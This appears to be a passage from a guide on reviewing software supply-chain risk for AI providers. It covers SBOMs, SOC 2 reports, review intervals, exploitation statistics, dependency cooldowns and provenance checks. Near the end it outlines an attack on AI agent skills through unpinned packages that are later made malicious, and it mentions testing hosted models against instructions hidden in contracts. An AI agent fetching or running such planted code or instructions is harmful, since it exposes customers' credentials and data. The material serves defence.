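If the same version of the same tool made both SBOMs and they differ, something in the build probably isn't pinned. Identical SBOMs don't prove that everything is pinned, because an unpinned package may not have had a new release that week.

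The last test would have exposed LiteLLM's weakness before March. For each job, the reviewer should ask what an attacker could take if the tool running there became malicious. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), published in final form in September 2026, advises US agencies and cloud companies on preventing token forgery and theft.

### Reading a supplier's SOC 2 report

A provider usually can't inspect its suppliers' systems, so it relies on audit reports. The most common in the US is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three to twelve months.

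A review first checks whether the audit report covers the right product and risks. Every such report covers security, but availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy are optional. If a report on a key service leaves out availability, it offers no assurance about outages.

The reviewer then checks which dates the audit report covers. Suppose a report covers the year to 30 September 2026 and the supplier issues it in November. Just before the next one arrives in November 2027, the newest audited evidence is more than 13 months old. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor hasn't tested that statement.

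The auditor's opinion is "unqualified" if the controls met the criteria and "qualified" if some did not. An unqualified report can still contain exceptions, which are individual tests that failed. For example, the auditor might find that 2 of 25 former employees kept their accounts for a week after leaving. The supplier usually adds a response, which is useful if the supplier has established whether those accounts could reach customer data and whether anyone used them, but weak if it only promises more training.

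A report with no exceptions is limited by the size of the auditor's samples. If a control fails 5% of the time, the chance that a random sample of 25 cases contains no failures is

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28,

so the auditor would miss the problem more than a quarter of the time.

Many readers skip the audit report's section on "complementary user entity controls", the tasks the supplier leaves to its customers. These may include restricting who can create API keys, removing access for people who leave and turning on logging. If the provider does none of them, the supplier's controls may not protect it, even if the audit result is good. The reviewer should copy each task into the provider's checklist and give it an owner.

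Finally, the report lists the supplier's own important suppliers, called subservice organisations. The auditor either tests their controls too (the "inclusive" method) or, more commonly, leaves them out (the "carve-out" method). If a gateway company carves out its cloud host, the gateway company's report doesn't cover the host's data centres or key service. The provider then needs the host's own report, and should check that the two reports cover overlapping periods.

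### What the standards require, and how often

Several standards and laws require supplier reviews, but few of them fix an interval. Annex A of the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001 covers suppliers in controls 5.19 to 5.23, and control 5.22 requires an organisation to monitor and review its suppliers "regularly". Control SR-6 in NIST's guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, lets an organisation decide how often to assess its suppliers. In July 2026, NIST added a quick-start guide to the minimum research an organisation should do on a potential supplier.

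Article 28 of the GDPR requires an AI provider that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's written authorisation before using a subprocessor. If that authorisation is general, the provider must tell the customer about planned changes of subprocessor so that the customer can object. The provider must also impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor. It must let the customer audit its own compliance, but the article doesn't set how often audits should happen.

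The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is stricter, but it binds banks, insurers and other financial firms, not most of their suppliers. Under Article 28, a financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and report new ones to its regulator at least yearly. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 requires the contract to let the firm inspect and audit the supplier. An AI provider that sells to a bank will therefore encounter these duties as contract terms, and should have its list of subcontractors ready.

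The intervals in the middle column below are suggestions for a small or medium-sized provider:

| Calendar check | Suggested interval | Interval in the standards |
|---|---|---|
| New SBOM | Every build | Every build or release (CISA) |
| Key-use logs | Monthly | "More frequent" than other audits, with no number (NIST SP 800-57, section 9.4) |
| Key permissions and protections | Quarterly | "Periodic" (the same section) |
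| Library support dates, cluster roles and pipeline secrets | Quarterly | "Regularly" for testing security measures in general (GDPR, Article 32) |
| Revocation test | Every six months | None specified |
| Algorithms and protocols in use | Quarterly during the post-quantum migration, then yearly | At least every 12 months for systems that handle card payments (PCI DSS, requirement 12.3.3) |
| Supplier reports | Yearly | "Regularly" (ISO/IEC 27001); the organisation's choice (SP 800-161) |
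| Subcontractor details for financial customers | Yearly | At least yearly for the customer's own report (DORA, Article 28) |

If a standard doesn't specify how often to do reviews, the provider has to set an interval in its own policy, and its auditor will test whether the provider kept to it. A company that promises monthly reviews but completes only four a year may get an exception in its SOC 2 report, even though the same four reviews would have met a quarterly policy.

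Some checks can't wait for a date in the calendar:

| Event | Check |
|---|---|
| A supplier reports a breach | Replace every credential the supplier held and search the logs for their use |
| A serious flaw appears in a rank 1 component | Find every copy and test whether outsiders can reach it |
| Someone suspects that a key has leaked | Stop encrypting with it and find everything it protects |
| An employee with access to keys leaves or changes jobs | Remove the permissions that day |
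| A supplier adds a subprocessor | Decide whether to object before the notice period ends |
| Researchers weaken an algorithm | Use the CBOM to find the affected connections and stored data |

Section 5.5 of SP 800-57 requires the owner of a leaked key to revoke it and stop using it to protect new data. The owner may still use it to decrypt old data if the risk is acceptable, which gives the provider time to re-encrypt its files.

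### One quarterly record

Fernlea is a fictional company that sells a contract-search product to 200 businesses. This is the record of its review on 1 December 2026:

| Finding | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that reads uploaded contracts contains a second copy of OpenSSL, version 3.0, which lost free updates in September | Rebuild it with OpenSSL 3.5 | Head of documents | 4 December |
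| The security scanner can read the token that publishes the gateway | Move the scanner to a separate job | Build engineer | 8 December |
| The export service may call Decrypt but hasn't done so for 180 days | Ask its users, then remove the permission | Platform lead | 11 December |
| In the revocation test, search results stayed readable for 94 minutes, but contracts promise 60 | Shorten the search service's key cache | Search lead | 15 January |
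| The log host's SOC 2 report ended in March and carves out its cloud host | Obtain a newer report and the cloud host's own | Compliance manager | 29 January |
| Accepted risk: the master keys exist in one region, so customers lose access to files if its key service is down for longer than the one-hour cache lasts | None. A second region would cost $9,000 a month, and contracts allow eight hours' downtime a quarter | Chief executive | Reconsider by 1 June 2027, or after any key-service outage longer than an hour |

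The old copy of OpenSSL has the earliest deadline because it reads files from strangers in a program that can decrypt customers' contracts. The missing audit reports can wait longer, since getting them won't by itself remove a weakness.

Fernlea's chief executive accepted the single-region risk because an engineer shouldn't have to decide alone how to weigh money against downtime for every customer. The record includes the reason for accepting the risk so that a later reviewer can check whether it still holds. If Fernlea signs a hospital that can tolerate only one hour's downtime, the reason no longer applies, whatever the date.

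To close a finding, the reviewer repeats the test that produced it. For the search service, the reviewer withdraws the sandbox key again and times how long the results stay readable.

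## Does periodic review catch failures in time?

If a provider reviews its dependencies every T days and a problem arises at a random time between two reviews, the next review is T/2 days away on average. A quarterly review therefore finds a new problem after about 45 days on average. If the problem lasts only w days, and w is less than T, the chance that a review happens during that time is w/T.

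A quarterly review would have had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of falling within the roughly 40 minutes that LiteLLM said its malicious versions were available (40 of the 129,600 minutes in 90 days). With PyPI's longer figure of 2 hours 32 minutes, the chance rises to about 12 in 10,000. For even a 50% chance of checking during that longer window, the provider would have to check about every five hours, which is practical only if software does it. A later review could find traces of the release, but by then the attackers would have the credentials.

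### How quickly attackers use known flaws

An ordinary flaw usually lasts much longer than a malicious release, because the provider's copy stays vulnerable until someone updates it. A review can help if it comes before the first attack.

CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, measured how soon attackers used a proof of concept (public code that demonstrates an attack) after its release. In the first half of 2026, 88% of observed exploitation of flaws with such code came within 48 hours of the code's release. The figure leaves out proofs of concept that nobody used, so it doesn't show what share of them attackers took up. Comparing it with earlier years is also risky because, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), earlier editions of the report counted only intrusions by a person at a keyboard, while this one includes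 automated attacks. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, gives a newer figure of 91%, with the fastest attack after 35 minutes.

CrowdSec makes free software that detects attacks on servers and reports them to a shared network. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws, all reachable from the internet, that it tracked between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of these flaws within a day of their publication, another 27% within a week, and another 22% within 30 days.

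These numbers put a ceiling on what a review can do. Assume, generously, that every attack came on the last day of its range and that the remaining 15% of flaws always waited for the review. A 90-day review would then come before the first attack in at most

0.36 × 1/90 + 0.27 × 7/90 + 0.22 × 30/90 + 0.15 ≈ 0.25

of cases.

| Interval between reviews | Exploited flaws it could find before the first attack |
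|---|---|
| 90 days | At most 25% |
| 30 days | At most 45% |
| 7 days | At most 69% |

The provider would still have to install the fix after finding the flaw.

Data from the security company VulnCheck suggest a slower pace. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 200 of the flaws (roughly 40%) reached the list within a month of publication, compared with 85% in CrowdSec's data. The difference is probably because VulnCheck includes flaws of any age in any kind of software, while CrowdSec covers only software exposed to the internet. An AI provider's gateway or web server is more like the software in CrowdSec's sample.

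Attackers had used 23% of the flaws in VulnCheck's data on or before the day of publication, so checking a public list could not have caught those flaws before attackers used them. The data also includes 28 flaws in AI products. In attacks on LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, VulnCheck saw intruders collect credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

Most published flaws never reach a list of exploited flaws. VulnCheck added 1.4 to its list for every 100 published in the same period. A provider therefore doesn't need to treat every flaw as an emergency, but it needs to hear quickly when attackers start using one. Since June 2026, CISA has given federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous exploited flaws in systems open to the internet. CrowdSec reports that more than a third of the flaws it tracked came under attack before such a deadline would have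 passed.

### What a more frequent check still misses

A provider can have software compare its SBOMs with a database of known flaws every day, which cuts the average wait from 45 days to half a day. However, the check can find flaws only in components the SBOMs list, and SBOM tools often leave some out.

The database is also incomplete, because a flaw has to be discovered before anyone can list it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable JavaScript package and the publication of its flaw. A provider could have run 23 quarterly reviews or more than 2,000 daily scans in that time without a warning. The study also found that 21.6% of about 1.08 million packages had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their dependencies, so a daily scan is likely to produce many alerts about flaws already listed.

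Sometimes the dangerous code doesn't exist yet at the time of the review. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated using "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. A skill's script names a Python package without fixing its version. When someone reviews the skill, the package is harmless or missing from the registry. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the script downloads it the next time it runs, even though the skill itself hasn't changed. Pinning the package to a fixed version prevents this attack, so a reviewer should reject an unpinned dependency even if its current version is clean.

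Hosted models raise a similar difficulty because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, a model company can change the model behind its API without the customer's involvement. If a provider tests in March how well a model resists instructions hidden in a contract, the result may no longer hold in May. Repeating that test automatically would be safer than waiting for the next review.

### How long updates take

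*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined how fixes spread through Maven, the main system for distributing Java packages. Maintainers sometimes release a fix before they disclose the flaw, which gives other projects a chance to update before attackers learn of the flaw. Most projects missed that chance because they updated on their usual schedule. Some other flaws were disclosed weeks or months before a fix was available.

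Most of the delay came before anyone had opened a request to make the update. This fits data in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Dependabot is GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. Among 1,158 popular projects that had accepted at least one proposal, the typical project took less than a day to accept one. That figure excludes proposals that developers ignored, and an older study the paper cites found that developers accepted only about a third of automated proposals.

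A provider would probably gain more by automating update proposals than by telling engineers to approve updates faster. In the Maven study, delays were shortest in projects where Dependabot proposed every new version, but few projects had turned this on.

### How often anyone checks where a release came from

A package can carry provenance, a signed record of the source code and build pipeline that produced it. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) sampled npm packages with regular releases and found signed provenance on 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones.

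Far fewer people seem to check provenance. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if its provenance is weaker than that of an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37% exempted some releases from it. The count leaves out private projects and other ways of checking, so it doesn't measure the share of all developers who check provenance.

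Santos-Grueiro also tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It would have flagged 17 of them. It would have missed all four releases in the group that included LiteLLM, because LiteLLM had never published provenance, so none could go missing. Attackers could also have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own provenance, since the rule doesn't check whose pipeline produced it.

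The rule can also block legitimate software. It prevented the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. Fourteen of those failures came from one security fix, version 6.3.1 of the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance. A provider using the rule should exempt only that version, because exempting the whole package could let a later malicious release through.

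### Waiting before installing a release

Attackers who publish a malicious release need people to install it before anyone notices. A provider can avoid many of these releases by refusing any version less than a few days old, a delay often called a cooldown. But the delay also postpones fixes for flaws that attackers already know about.

The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's test stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Waiting one day before installing a new release would have kept out 36 of them, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. It is not known when the remaining one was removed. The others were all removed within 2.5 days, so waiting three days would have worked as well as waiting seven.

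Other collections contain more long-lived attacks. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), security engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that two had lasted a week or more. Both samples may make waiting look better than it is, because they include only attacks that someone discovered. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that a delay does little against a backdoor that stays dormant, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. A delay also wouldn't have stopped the altered Trivy tags, because the attackers changed versions that were already old.

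Delaying installation also depends on other people finding the malware. FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack because it had installed the new version and a machine crashed. If everyone waited three days, discovery would depend on automated scanners and researchers who examine new releases without deploying them.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, a blog post by alexsavio, makes the strongest case against waiting, using a simulation. The simulation assumes that a provider's packages have 25 newly published flaws a year and one malicious release every ten years. The provider installs ordinary updates weekly and security fixes within a day, unless the waiting rule prevents it. The simulation also assumes that detection takes an average of half a day for half of all malicious releases, three days for 30%, and 60 days for 20%.

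| Wait | Days of exposure to known flaws per year | Break-ins prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | None |
| 1 day | 25 | 1 in 368 years |
| 2 days | 50 | 1 in 193 years |
| 7 days | 175 | 1 in 75 years |
| 14 days | 350 | 1 in 56 years |
| 30 days | 750 | 1 in 46 years |

(If two flaws are open on the same day, that counts as two days of exposure.)

An eight-day wait adds 175 days of exposure a year and prevents 0.0145 break-ins. It is worthwhile only if one break-in does as much damage as

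175 ÷ 0.0145 ≈ 12,000

days of exposure to a known flaw. alexsavio thinks most companies are nowhere near that ratio, but that payment and identity companies may be above it. An AI provider that holds many customers' credentials may belong with them. A one-day wait costs nothing in this model because the provider takes a day to install a fix anyway.

The simulation's inputs are guesses, and alexsavio says the 12,000 could plausibly be anything from 6,000 to 30,000. The results depend heavily on the assumed time to discovery. If a malicious release lasts 3.1 hours, Santos-Grueiro's median, a provider that updates at one random moment each week has only about a 2% chance of installing it. In the simulation, the chance without a wait is 34%, mainly because some malicious releases stay hidden for months. A provider that updates weekly may therefore gain less from waiting than the simulation suggests.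 A build pipeline that fetches the newest packages dozens of times a day would gain much more, since it would probably install a malicious release within hours.

In this model, exempting security fixes from the delay removes nearly all of its downside. Exposure to known flaws then stays at 25 days a year however long the provider delays other releases, and the delay still prevents just as many break-ins. alexsavio favours such an exemption but knew of no major Python installer that offered one.

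In July 2026, Dependabot began waiting three days by default before proposing ordinary updates, while still proposing security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Before that, projects had to set a delay themselves. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so by the end of April, most often choosing seven days. A few exempted particular packages, including cryptographic libraries, so that fixes would arrive quickly.

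The exemption works only if someone has identified the release as a security fix. OpenSSL fixed HollowByte without an advisory, so a tool would have treated that release as an ordinary update and delayed it. The same happens whenever a Java project releases a fix before disclosing the flaw. For most AI providers, a wait of one to three days with an exemption for security fixes seems a reasonable compromise. Engineers should also be able to override the wait for libraries that read files from untrusted sources.

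### What an audit certificate proves

A supplier's security certificate is reliable only if the audit behind it was done properly. In March 2026, an anonymous post accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of supplying fabricated evidence and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve denied the allegations, saying that independent auditors issue the reports and that, like its competitors, it gives customers templates for documenting their procedures. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve.

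The connection doesn't show that a poor audit led to the LiteLLM attack. A careful auditor could have missed the weakness too, because a SOC 2 audit tests the controls that a company describes. If a company hasn't thought to prevent its scanner from reading its publishing token, it may not describe a control for that. The auditor could then find that every described control worked even though the scanner could read the token.

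A certificate also covers an organisation over a past period, not the particular file a customer installs today, so LiteLLM's certificates couldn't have shown whether version 1.82.8 was safe. Certificates can still be useful evidence of routine practices, such as removing former employees' accounts, if the auditor is independent and tested those practices. Before relying on a report, a customer can check the auditor's licence and whether the description matches the supplier's product. Passages that would fit any company are a reason to ask for the underlying evidence.

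### Where a calendar works well

Many of the weaknesses that make an attack worse last for months or years. Suppose an export service still has permission to decrypt files it no longer needs to read, and without a review nobody would notice for three years. A quarterly review would remove the permission after 45 days on average, cutting the exposure by 96%. A monthly review would cut it by nearly 99% but take three times the work.

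Removing the permission also limits attacks that the review could never detect. If a malicious package gets into the export service for 40 minutes the following spring, it can't use a permission that the provider removed in January.

A reviewer gets several chances to find a weakness that changes slowly. If each review has a 50% chance of finding it, four independent reviews have a 94% chance. In practice the chance is lower, because a reviewer who uses the same checklist each time tends to miss the same things. Having a different person do one review a year would help.

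Periodic review works well for expiring support because maintainers usually announce the end date long in advance. Abandoned software is harder to spot because its maintainers may never announce that they have stopped. *MALTA* (2026) explains that a version check can miss it because a provider with the last version ever released appears fully up to date. A reviewer should therefore also check when the maintainers last released something or answered a security report.

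Providers usually get years of warning when an algorithm is ageing. With the December 2026 announcements they got very little, so those that already had a list of their P-256 keys had an advantage.

Reliance on a single supplier rarely triggers an alert, because nothing is broken. It can grow through a series of sensible decisions, such as putting the database, the master keys and the employee sign-in system with the same cloud company. Moving one of them can take months, so finding the problem 45 days sooner would make little difference. The provider needs to decide regularly whether the convenience is still worth the risk, and a quarterly or yearly review is a good time to do it.
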